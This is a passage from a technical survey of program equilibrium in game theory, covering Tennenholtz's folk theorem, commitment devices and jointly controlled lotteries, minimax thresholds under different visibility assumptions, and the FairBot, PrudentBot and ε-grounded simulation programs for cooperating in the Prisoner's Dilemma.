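A player who gets exactly the minimax payoff can also deviate without losing anything. In the boundary case of the running Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 defects two thirds of the time and gets about 4.33, while player 2 always cooperates and gets exactly 1. If player 2 instead submits a program that always defects, player 1's program responds by always defecting. Player 2 still gets 1, but player 1 drops from 4.33 to 1. The original pair of programs is an equilibrium because the definition requires only that no deviation be profitable, but it depends on player 2 choosing the program that is better for player 1 when both are equally good for player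 2. With mutual cooperation, by contrast, a player who changes the text of their program lowers their own payoff by at least 2.

Without these boundary cases, the theorem would not cover games like Matching Pennies. In that game, Tennenholtz's program tosses a fair coin whether or not the two program texts match, which sustains a payoff of 0 for each player.

Boundary outcomes are also sensitive to rounding. The formal language allows any real number as a probability, but Tennenholtz notes in a footnote that a real computer stores only a limited number of digits. With k binary digits, it can represent probabilities to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. He says his results can be adapted to this limit but omits the details.

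Rounding matters at the threshold because no finite number of binary digits represents two thirds exactly. With eight digits, the nearest probabilities are 170/256 and 171/256. If player 1 defects with probability 170/256, player 2 gets about 1.008 and the outcome is an equilibrium with a tiny margin. If the computer rounds to 171/256, player 2 gets about 0.996, which is less than constant defection guarantees, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. An outcome with a positive margin does not have this problem, because with enough digits the rounding error is smaller than the margin.

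Punishments also become less precise. In Battle of the Sexes, the punisher holds the other person to 2/3 by going to that person's favourite film with probability 1/3. With eight binary digits, the closest available probability is 85/256, which lets the other person get about 0.668 by going to the other film. An outcome that gives that person 0.667 is individually rational in the original game, but this punishment is slightly too weak to deter deviation from it. Both halves of the theorem hold again if one computes the feasible and minimax payoffs using only the probabilities that the computer can store.

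### Why the punishers go through with it

Punishment in a program game is credible without further conditions because each player's only decision is which program to submit. By the time a program finds a mismatch, its player has no choice left. Szentes makes the same point about contracts, which let the parties commit to punishing a deviator even though they interact only once.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's matching game, all three players get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. When the game is repeated, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4.

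Suppose the actions are A and B, and player 1 always chooses A, player 2 chooses A half the time, and player 3 chooses A a fifth of the time. The choices match only when all three are A, so everyone gets 0.1. This is above the minimax payoff of 0, and Tennenholtz's program makes it an equilibrium. If the others did not react, player 3 could raise everyone's payoff to 0.5 by always choosing A. But player 3 would have to submit a different text, and player 1's program would respond with A and player 2's with B. All three would then get 0. Players 1 and 2 would each get 0.5 less than if their programs had not reacted, and they could not stop the punishment.

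If the other players submit the original program, a player gains nothing by removing the punishments that would also hurt the punisher. In equilibrium every comparison succeeds, so no program ever carries out a punishment. The edited program would also be a different text, so the others' programs would punish it like any other deviation.

Random punishments need no special incentives either, because the probabilities are written in the program.

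All this assumes that the programs bind the players. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the strategies they select, and he assumes that those strategies are played. If a player could see a program's output and then act differently, or replace the program after reading the others, the threat would need other support, as it does in a repeated game.

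### Exact copies and separate coin tosses

The main practical weakness, which Howard noticed in MIRROR, is that the equilibrium requires everyone to submit exactly the same text. Oesterheld mentions two programmers with the same idea, one of whom writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Their programs defect against each other. So do programs written in different languages, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out with the example of C++ and Python.

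The general program makes agreement harder still. The players must settle on one outcome from possibly infinitely many, because the outcome is written into the table. They must also choose the same punishments wherever several would work, and write everything down identically. They can do this easily if they talk beforehand and one of them sends the others a file, but they are unlikely to manage it if they work independently.

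A failed match can be worse than having no program equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player game with costly punishment, if two players intend to cooperate and get 1 each but submit slightly different copies of the program, they will punish each other and get −1 each. Either could have guaranteed 0 by submitting a program that always cooperates. Individual rationality removes the incentive to deviate alone, but it does not protect players who fail to coordinate.

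It is harder than it seems to loosen the comparison safely. Oesterheld recalls a tournament, held around 2014, in which many programs checked their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway. Requiring an exact copy is safe because an identical program will respond in the same way, which can't be inferred from a single matching word.

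A natural alternative is to cooperate with any program that behaves in the same way. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) consider this in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* and point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. Even with a perfect test, the programs written by Oesterheld's two programmers would not cooperate. As his interviewer, Daniel Filan, observes, they behave differently, since each cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the other. Later authors replaced the comparison of texts with proofs or simulations of what the opponent will do.

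The other limit is on which payoffs are feasible. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, so, as he notes, the theorem does not cover mixtures of outcomes that need a joint draw. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe a game in which two players each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, both get 0. Each player's minimax payoff is 2. A single coin toss to decide who relinquishes would give each player 5 on average, but Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover that result. The highest equal payoff it covers is 3.125, which the players reach by each fighting independently with probability 5/8.

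## Which minimax payoff applies, 2007 to 2021

Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, which limits the outcomes they can aim for and, with three or more players, the punishments they can threaten. In later models, players can randomise together, or a program can learn what its opponent will do before it acts. Each change can move the threshold that an equilibrium payoff must reach. In one two-player game below, the harshest punishment leaves a deviator with a payoff of 1, 2 or 3, depending on who can see whose choice.

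### Commitment devices and joint lotteries

Kalai and colleagues replaced programs with the more general commitment device, which picks an action for its player in response to the opponent's device. Their example is a divorce with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. It is an equilibrium for each spouse to hire a flexible lawyer, because a spouse who hires a tough one, or goes without a lawyer, meets an aggressive opponent.

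The commitments must also be voluntary, so each player can still play the base game without committing. In the model, each player has a "neutral" device for every action, which plays that action whatever device the opponent uses. Under a private-play clause, each of the opponent's devices must respond the same way to all of a player's neutral devices, so an uncommitted player's choice stays hidden.

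This clause guarantees each player at least the minimax payoff in every equilibrium. The opponent acts with the same probabilities against all of a player's neutral devices, so the player can choose the one whose action is the best response to those probabilities.

The commitment folk theorem states that every finite two-player game has a single voluntary set of devices whose equilibria produce all the individually rational payoffs that are feasible with correlation. To prove it, Kalai and colleagues used a jointly controlled lottery, which lets two players toss a coin together without trusting each other or a third party. They credit the idea to Blum and to Aumann and Maschler.

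Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, and the result is the fractional part of the sum. For example, if the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. If either player draws their number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly distributed whatever the other submits, so neither player can bias the lottery alone.

The game of fighting and relinquishing, in which each player's minimax payoff is 2, shows what this adds. A lone fighter gets 10, two fighters get 2 each, and a player who relinquishes gets nothing. If both players fight independently with probability p, each expects

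2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p²,

which is never more than 3.125. Even at that maximum, both fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time.

To get 5 each, the players submit devices that contain a joint plan, a random number and a fallback action, which is to fight. Under the plan, player 1 fights alone if a lottery based on the random numbers gives a result below 1/2, and player 2 fights alone otherwise. If both devices contain the same plan, the players carry it out. If the plans differ, or if one device is neutral, both play their fallback actions. Changing only the number doesn't affect the odds, and a player who changes the plan faces an opponent who fights and so gets at most 2.

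These devices achieve more than Tennenholtz's programs, although they output a single action and his programs can output probabilities. They do so because each player draws a random number before submitting a device, and both players' actions can then depend on both numbers. Tennenholtz considered only equilibria in which the players choose their programs without randomising.

The full theorem requires infinitely many devices in most games. For games with rational payoffs, Kalai and colleagues show that a finite set is enough only if the individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the fighting game, these payoffs form a triangle with corners (2,2), (2,8) and (8,2), so a finite set is not enough. However, for any n the players choose, a finite set is enough for all plans whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n.

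A legal contract could contain the same kind of lottery. In a custody dispute, for example, each parent could seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, and the contract could award custody to one parent if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. If the messages have to be public, a parent can publish the product of either two or three large primes. Nobody else can feasibly count the factors, but the parent can reveal them later.

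The lottery depends on fair random draws. If one parent writes 1 with probability 60%, the other can make a match 60% or 40% likely. Solan, Solan and Solan (2018, *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins*) solve this problem by repeating the tosses and scoring each pair of results so that neither side alone can change the average score. After enough tosses, the suitably scaled total is approximately normally distributed, and the players can divide its range into intervals with whatever probabilities they want.

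### Punishments that the deviator can see

Kalai and colleagues made the fighting game harder by giving each player two styles of fighting. The trendsetter's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trendsetter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trendsetter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trendsetter: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

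When both fight, the copier wants the styles to match and the trendsetter wants them to differ. A trendsetter who uses each style half the time holds the copier to an expected payoff of 2, and the copier can do the same to the trendsetter.

But a device outputs a single action, so the trendsetter has to toss the coin in advance and submit a device whose fallback is either style A or style B. If the copier's device can read the fallback, it can match the style and get 3. The coin toss then no longer helps the trendsetter, and the copier's threshold rises from 2 to 3, the minimax payoff in pure strategies.

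Whether the fallback style is hidden or visible matters when outcomes are unequal. Suppose that under a plan the trendsetter fights alone 75% of the time and the copier 25%, for average payoffs of 7.5 and 2.5. The copier would get only 2 by deviating if the fallback style is hidden, but 3 if it is visible. Since 3 is more than 2.5, the plan is not an equilibrium when the style is visible.

Kalai and colleagues solve the problem by excluding devices that react to the opponent's fallback action. They also suggest devices that punish an opponent's device for reacting this way. Tennenholtz's programs need neither remedy, because their text contains only the probabilities and the action is drawn later.

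The private-play clause prevents the reverse problem, in which the trendsetter's device responds to an uncommitted copier's choice of style by using the other one, leaving the copier with 1. Without the clause, tossing a coin before choosing a neutral device would not help, because the trendsetter's device would respond to the result. With it, a copier who picks between the two styles by tossing a fair coin gets at least 2 on average.

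### Separate and joint punishment with three players

When two players punish a third, the threshold also depends on whether the punishers can coordinate their random choices. Suppose players 1 and 2 each pick 0 or 1, and player 3 picks A or B. If player 3 picks A, player 3's payoff is 0 when both of the others pick 0, and 1 otherwise. If player 3 picks B, the payoff is 0 when both of the others pick 1, and 1 otherwise. This is the three-person coin game from the discussion of Tennenholtz's theorem, with 1 added to player 3's payoffs.

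If the punishers use pure strategies, player 3 can always get a payoff of 1. B gives player 3 that payoff when both punishers pick 0, A does when both pick 1, and either action does when they pick differently.

If players 1 and 2 randomise separately, picking 1 with probabilities p and q, player 3 expects 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from A and 1 − pq from B. The punishers want both (1 − p)(1 − q) and pq to be large. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so they cannot both exceed 1/4. Setting p = q = 1/2 makes both equal to 1/4, so player 3's minimax payoff is 3/4.

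If the punishers can randomise jointly, they toss one coin and both pick 0 or both pick 1. Player 3 then expects 1/2 from either action. The punishers cannot push this below 1/2, because the probability that both pick 0 and the probability that both pick 1 add up to at most 1.

Player 3 can also guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin between A and B. Punishers who randomise jointly act as a single opponent, as *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) explains for teams in general. Von Neumann's theorem therefore applies, so the minimax and maximin payoffs are equal. With more than two players, these payoffs can differ if the punishers randomise independently.

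To see which outcomes each level admits, suppose players 1 and 2 each get 1 when player 3 gets 0, and get 0 otherwise. Their own minimax payoffs are 0, so only player 3's threshold restricts the outcome:

- With pure punishments, player 3 must always get 1, and players 1 and 2 get nothing.
- With separate randomisation, player 3 must get at least 3/4, and the other two can average up to 1/4 each.
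- With joint randomisation, player 3 must get at least 1/2, and the other two can average up to 1/2 each.

For example, an outcome that gives player 3 an average of 0.6 is an equilibrium only if players 1 and 2 correlate their punishments. If they randomize independently, player 3 gains 0.15 by deviating.

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, worked out how large this difference can be. They consider a team whose members all want to lower an adversary's payoff, and scale the team's payoff to lie between 0 and 1. With n players, including the adversary, and m actions each, the team can get up to mⁿ⁻² times as much by randomising jointly as by randomising separately. In the example, the team's payoff is 1 minus player 3's, so it gets 1/2 instead of 1/4, which is the maximum ratio of 2 for three players with two actions each. With four players and three actions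 each, the ratio can reach 9.

Separate punishments are also harder to compute. The best joint punishment is the solution to a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of punishers. Finding the best separate punishment is computationally hard. Its probabilities can be irrational even with two punishers, and a program that stores a limited number of digits can then only approximate them.

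Basilico and colleagues give a quick way to turn a joint punishment into a separate one. One team member plays each action as often as in the joint punishment, and each of the others chooses uniformly among the actions they sometimes play in it. This keeps at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of the team's payoff. In the example, it replaces the shared coin with two separate fair coins, which is the best the team can do separately.

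Kalai and colleagues remark that their method extends to any number of players if the punishers are allowed to correlate their actions. Players 1 and 2 could each put a random number in their device and use the fractional part of the sum to decide whether both pick 0 or both pick 1. But this fails if player 3's device can read both numbers, because it can then calculate the result and choose the safe action, which gives player 3 a payoff of 1. The punishers therefore do worse with a joint coin toss that the deviator can see than with two separate hidden tosses.

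In the 2007 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues left this choice open to anyone modelling more than two players. They asked whether the punishers may correlate in secret, and whether a coalition may have devices that only its own members' devices can see. The same issue arises for simulation-based programs that use shared randomness.

### Fortnow's discounted computation time

In Fortnow's two-player model, the punisher sees the deviator's action. A program can run the opponent's program, but each player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps their program runs and δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts gets zero, which is the lowest possible payoff because all payoffs in the base game are at least zero. If only one program halts, its player gets the highest payoff possible with the action it chose, discounted for its running time, so a player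 can't hurt an opponent by stalling.

The programs are deterministic, but players can randomise when choosing them. In equilibrium, each player tosses coins and writes the results into the program as a string of zeros and ones. Each program checks that the opponent's program is the expected one, apart from the string. If it is, the program compares the two strings digit by digit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and uses the result to look up its part of the joint outcome in a table. This is another jointly controlled lottery, since the result is random if either string is.

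If the opponent's program is not the expected one, the punisher's program runs it to get its action, then chooses the reply that gives the deviator the lowest payoff. In the game with two fighting styles, the punisher responds to a deviating copier with the opposite style, so the copier gets 1 whichever style it uses. Tossing a coin before choosing a program doesn't help the copier, because the punisher's program runs the program that the copier submitted. If the copier's program first tries to compute the punisher's reply, the two programs may simulate each other forever, which gives the copier zero.

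A deviator can therefore get no more than the pure maximin, the highest payoff that a single action guarantees. Fortnow mostly calls this bound the "pure minimax", though his definitions use both names. In the game with two styles, the pure minimax is 3 and the pure maximin is 1, and the punishment in his proof limits a deviator to 1. An outcome in which the trendsetter fights alone 85% of the time gives the copier 1.5, so Fortnow's theorem covers it but the theorems of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues do not.

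In the two example games, the thresholds are:

| Who can see what | Either player, two fighting styles | Player 3, three-player game |
|---|---|---|
| The deviator sees the punishers' actions (pure minimax) | 3 | 1 |
| Neither side sees the other's draws, and punishers randomise separately | 2 | 3/4 |
| Neither side sees the other's draws, and punishers randomise jointly | 2 | 1/2 |
| The punishers see the deviator's action (pure maximin) | 1 | 0 |

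Fortnow's folk theorem covers any joint distribution of actions that gives both players at least this bound. For every ε > 0, there is a δ close enough to 1 that some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within ε of their expected payoff from that distribution. The match is only approximate because there are more possible distributions than programs, and because reading and comparing programs takes time, which lowers the payoffs a little.

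The cost of time also means that players need a strict margin. Fortnow suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹², in which case a program that runs for a million steps loses about a millionth of its player's payoff. A small margin covers this loss, but a player with no margin would rather skip the computation. His example is this game:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
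| **Player 1: D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing U and can never get more. The players can get average payoffs of 1 and 3 by playing (U,L) half the time and (D,R) half the time. These payoffs are individually rational, and Tennenholtz's theorem covers them, since the players can also get them if player 1 plays U with probability 2/3 and player 2 plays R.

With discounting, a program that checks the opponent's text leaves player 1 with slightly less than 1, so player 1 would do better to submit a program that plays U immediately. In equilibrium, player 1's program must therefore act without checking. It must also sometimes play U, because player 2 gets only 1 when player 1 plays D. Player 2 then does better with L than with R, and once player 2 always plays L, player 1 must always play U to get 1. The payoffs are then (1,5), and no equilibrium gives payoffs close to (1,3).

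Fortnow excludes such games by requiring that each player have some outcome above the bound. His proof then shifts a little probability onto those outcomes to create a margin for both players. The condition is too weak for this step, which needs an outcome that gives both players a margin at once. If the payoffs always add up to 4 and each player can guarantee 2 with a single action, any shift that raises one player's average above 2 pushes the other's below 2, even if each has some outcome above 2.

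The power of a punisher who moves second is clearest in a game with infinitely many actions. Two players each name an integer, and the larger number wins 100, with 50 each for a tie. There is no Nash equilibrium, because a player can respond to any strategy by naming a number large enough to win almost every time. The opponent's strategy therefore cannot hold a player much below 100, yet neither player can guarantee more than 0. If both minimax payoffs were set at 100, no outcome would be individually rational, because the two players' payoffs total only 100. In Fortnow's equilibrium, both programs name 1 if they recognise each other, and otherwise run the opponent's program and name a number one higher than its output. Each player gets almost 50, and a deviator gets nothing.

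### Punishment by recommendation

Devices and programs react to each other directly, but firms often can't make a contract depend on the text of a competitor's. Takuro Yamashita showed in 2010 that sellers can react to each other through their customers. Each seller commits to do whatever most buyers recommend. The buyers see all the offers, and if one seller deviates, they recommend that the others punish it. With at least three buyers, no buyer can change the result by dissenting alone, so each is willing to go along.

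Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, extended this to games in which every player can both make commitments and give recommendations. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with two added onlookers who have no actions of their own. Players 1 and 2 each commit to the action that at least two of the other three people recommend. If both have made this commitment, everyone recommends cooperation. If player 1 instead commits to defecting, the onlookers tell player 2 to defect too.

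When no player has private information, the equilibrium outcomes are the joint distributions that give every player at least the minimax payoff against correlated punishers. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had already proved a folk theorem for more than two players using contracts that refer to each other directly, but without randomisation.

Peters and Troncoso Valverde also show how punishers can correlate in secret. Every player encrypts a random number, along with any private information, and publishes the result before anyone knows whether a punishment will be necessary. Decrypting it takes two keys. The player gives one key to three of the others and the second key to a different three, so that two honest reports can outvote a false one. This requires seven players, including the sender. The players later pass on the keys they received, but send random ones to a deviator. The punishers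 can then add up the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum as a shared lottery result that the deviator doesn't know.

Because the players make their recommendations after they see a deviation, they can fit the punishment to what the deviator has committed to. The paper describes the deviator as "max-mined instead of being min-maxed". With complete information and correlated punishments, the max-min and min-max payoffs are equal by von Neumann's theorem, so fitting the punishment to the commitment doesn't lower the threshold. The two payoffs can differ when players have private information, as in a later folk theorem by Françoise Forges.

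These results require that the people who recommend punishments can reach every punisher. In *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2021) point out that buyers in many markets deal with only one seller. In one of their examples, each buyer can message only the seller they have joined, which makes it impossible to organise threats between sellers. Many feasible outcomes in this example give every seller more than the minimax payoff, but none is an equilibrium.

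In their other example, the buyers also choose which seller to join. Some equilibria give a seller less than the minimax payoff calculated from everyone's actions, so that payoff is no longer the right lower bound on equilibrium payoffs. The buyers' choices make payoffs jump, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply, and the seller's minimax payoff is above the maximin payoff even though there are only two sellers and both can randomise.

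A seller may also be able to avoid punishment by giving one of the buyers a reason not to take part in it. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, study a game in which two sellers have opposed interests. With ordinary mechanisms, recommendations can hold one seller to the lowest payoff in the game. But that seller can guarantee itself more by privately telling one buyer how its offer will depend on the buyers' messages, while leaving the others uninformed. This aligns the informed buyer's interests with the seller's, so the buyer no longer takes part in the punishment.

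### Rules that respond to actions

In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) returned to Nigel Howard's original idea of responding to the other player's action. A strategy in their model is a rule that assigns one of a player's own actions to every combination of the others' actions. The players carry out a combination of actions that fits everyone's rule. If several fit, they carry out one that is at least as good for every player as the rest. If no combination qualifies, everyone gets zero, the lowest payoff the model allows.

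This resolves the circular cases by assumption. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each match the other's action cooperate, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player matches and the other mismatches, both get zero.

For two players, Bastianello and Ismail prove that a pair of actions is an equilibrium outcome exactly when each player gets at least the pure maximin. Each player's rule is to play the intended action if the other does, and otherwise to choose the reply that hurts the other most. In the game with two fighting styles, all four combinations in which both players fight are equilibrium outcomes, including those in which one player gets only 1. For example, if both use style A, the trendsetter would like to switch to style B, but the copier would then follow its rule and switch to B too.

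A player can always guarantee the pure maximin by adopting a constant rule. The opponent's rule gives exactly one reply to a constant action, so the two rules cannot clash. Unlike a neutral device, a constant rule lets the opponent's reply depend on the player's action, which is why the floor is 1 here and 2 in the model of Kalai and colleagues. Requiring a payoff of at least the pure maximin is the same condition as Howard's test for general metarational outcomes.

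With more players, a constant rule no longer prevents a clash, because the other players' rules may be inconsistent with each other. Bastianello and Ismail state that with four or more players, every combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome. The idea is to choose the rules so that no player can create a new agreement alone, so any deviation that changes the outcome leads to a clash and a payoff of zero.

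Counting combinations of actions in games with two actions per player shows why the number four matters. If two combinations differ only in one player's action, exactly one of them fits that player's rule, so each rule fits half of all combinations. With three players there are 8 combinations, and each of the three rules fits 4, for a total of 12 matches. The intended outcome accounts for 3 of these matches, which leaves 9 among the other 7 combinations. At least one of those 7 therefore fits two players' rules, and the third player can adopt a rule that fits it too.

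With four players there are 16 combinations and 32 fits. The intended outcome accounts for 4 fits, leaving 28 among the other 15 combinations. One can then arrange the rules so that no other combination fits more than two players, and a single deviator cannot complete an agreement that needs four.

For three players, Bastianello and Ismail prove only that every game has at least one equilibrium with a Pareto-efficient outcome. With four or more, a player who could guarantee 5 in the base game may end up with 1, because refusing the agreement would give them 0. The floor on payoffs then comes from the assumption that a clash is at least as bad for everyone as any outcome of the game, rather than from the players' options in the base game.

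## Programs that prove or simulate, 2013 to 2022

CliqueBot also punishes programs that would have cooperated. A more forgiving program would respond to what the opponent does. The obvious rule is to cooperate if the opponent cooperates, but this is circular when both programs follow it.

Researchers found two ways to avoid this circularity. A program can search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or it can simulate the opponent's program but occasionally cooperate without running the simulation. Both methods make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only simulation requires players to receive strictly more than their minimax payoffs.

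### Conditions on the opponent's action

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge let a program's condition refer directly to the opponent's action. They call an outcome coherent if it meets the condition under which each player's program chooses its action. If player 1's program cooperates exactly when player 2 does, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be coherent. Player 1 therefore never gets the sucker's payoff, and player 2 can get 3 or 1 in the running game but never 5. Replacing a condition with a logically equivalent one doesn't change which outcomes are coherent.

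The circularity remains, however, so some pairs of programs have two coherent outcomes and others have none, as with the matching commitments that Kalai and colleagues describe. Van der Hoek and his co-authors don't regard this as a flaw, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none. But players who don't know which outcome will follow can't work out whether deviating would benefit them. Even deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases.

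### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that this approach does not give an algorithm. Their program FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. Axioms about numbers are enough because one can encode programs as numbers. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

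Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. Both proof searches succeed because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955: if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then has five steps:

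1. By its code, each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. A proof of P would include a proof that each program cooperates. Each FairBot would then have the proof it needs, so both would cooperate and P would be true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, since it follows from the two programs' code. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
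4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The fourth step is surprising, but its proof is short. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose S is provable. Then Peano arithmetic can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate, so by step 3 they do. This argument shows that if S is provable, both programs cooperate, which is what S asserts, so the argument is a proof of S. S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

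FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also describes the reverse, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Löb's argument, with the two actions swapped, shows that two copies of this program defect against each other. Its player can also get less than the minimax payoff if the limit on proof length is too low. With a limit of 10 characters, the program finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and its player gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

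### Why FairBot needs no margin

FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that the opponent cooperates too. As long as Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, a deviator can't defect against a cooperating FairBot, so it can't get the payoff of 5. It can get only 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, or 0 for cooperating while FairBot defects.

Let v be the payoff from mutual cooperation and m the payoff from mutual defection, which is the minimax payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A deviator against FairBot gets at most the larger of v and m, so deviating brings no gain whenever v ≥ m. Two FairBots would therefore be in equilibrium even if mutual cooperation paid exactly the minimax payoff. Like CliqueBot, FairBot punishes a deviator before the deviator has collected any payoff.

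Randomising does not help the deviator. If its program cooperates 99% of the time, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects and the deviator averages 0.01.

FairBot also guarantees its player a payoff of at least 1, because it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Barasz and colleagues call such programs unexploitable. CliqueBot is unexploitable too, but FairBot cooperates with far more opponents, including FairBots written in other programming languages and some that search for proofs from different axioms.

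Because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a player facing FairBot can switch to CooperateBot and still get 3. But CooperateBot always cooperates, so the other player could then switch to DefectBot and get 5. PrudentBot, a second program by Barasz and colleagues, prevents this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and CooperateBot gets 0. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

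PrudentBot searches for the second proof in Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic alone cannot rule out such a proof, because an inconsistent system would prove everything and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

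Researchers disagree about whether a program should exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host seriously ill, since nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld was less sure, because an opponent might randomise between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploited CooperateBot would then lose against the other program.

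### Proofs of limited length

No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot in this form cannot be run. Andrew Critch solved this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. His FairBot always halts because it checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates.

Two such programs both defect if k is very small, because they find no proof, but they cooperate if k is enormous. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when k is enormous, none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to run until they reached the limit.

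To show this, Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem in which the whole argument fits within the length limit k, even though it has to mention k. Writing k takes about log k digits. Doubling k doubles the permitted length but adds only one binary digit each time the proof writes the number, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

Critch's theorem covers any two programs that cooperate if they find a proof that the opponent cooperates, even if their code and search limits differ. Both limits must be large enough, and each program must search longer when its opponent's code is longer.

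A length limit doesn't weaken the punishment, because a short proof is as reliable as a long one. A deviator still gets at most the larger of v and m. But the limit hurts opponents that would have cooperated but whose cooperation takes too many characters to prove. This could be a serious problem in practice. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

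### Simulation that halts

A program can simulate its opponent without understanding how it works, even if the opponent is a neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent and still halts. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that action.

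When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a probability ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The probability of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates and each earlier program copies that action, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

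The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε = 0.1. The chance of 50 or more is then about 0.5%. Filan finds it wasteful to go back and forth so often for a result that never changes. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the simulations. Critch, Dennis and Russell dispute Oesterheld's earlier argument that simulation takes less computation than proof. They think a proof search can be faster if it first tries the hypotheses that would end the regress.

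Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The program's unconditional cooperation corresponds to cooperating in the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking at what the opponent did in the previous round.

### Why simulation needs a margin

The unconditional cooperation that makes the program halt also gives a deviator something to exploit. Suppose player 2 submits DefectBot against an ε-grounded FairBot. With probability ε, player 1's program cooperates anyway and player 2 gets M, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. Otherwise, it sees a defection in the simulation and defects, so player 2 gets m. The average is

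εM + (1 − ε)m.

This is no better than v, the payoff from mutual cooperation, if

ε ≤ (v − m)/(M − m).

In the running game, DefectBot gets 1 + 4ε and mutual cooperation gives 3, so ε can be at most 1/2 if deviating to DefectBot is to be unprofitable. The deviator does no better with a program that doesn't halt, provided that not halting counts as defecting. Player 1's program still cooperates with probability ε and otherwise gets stuck in the simulation, in which case both programs count as defecting.

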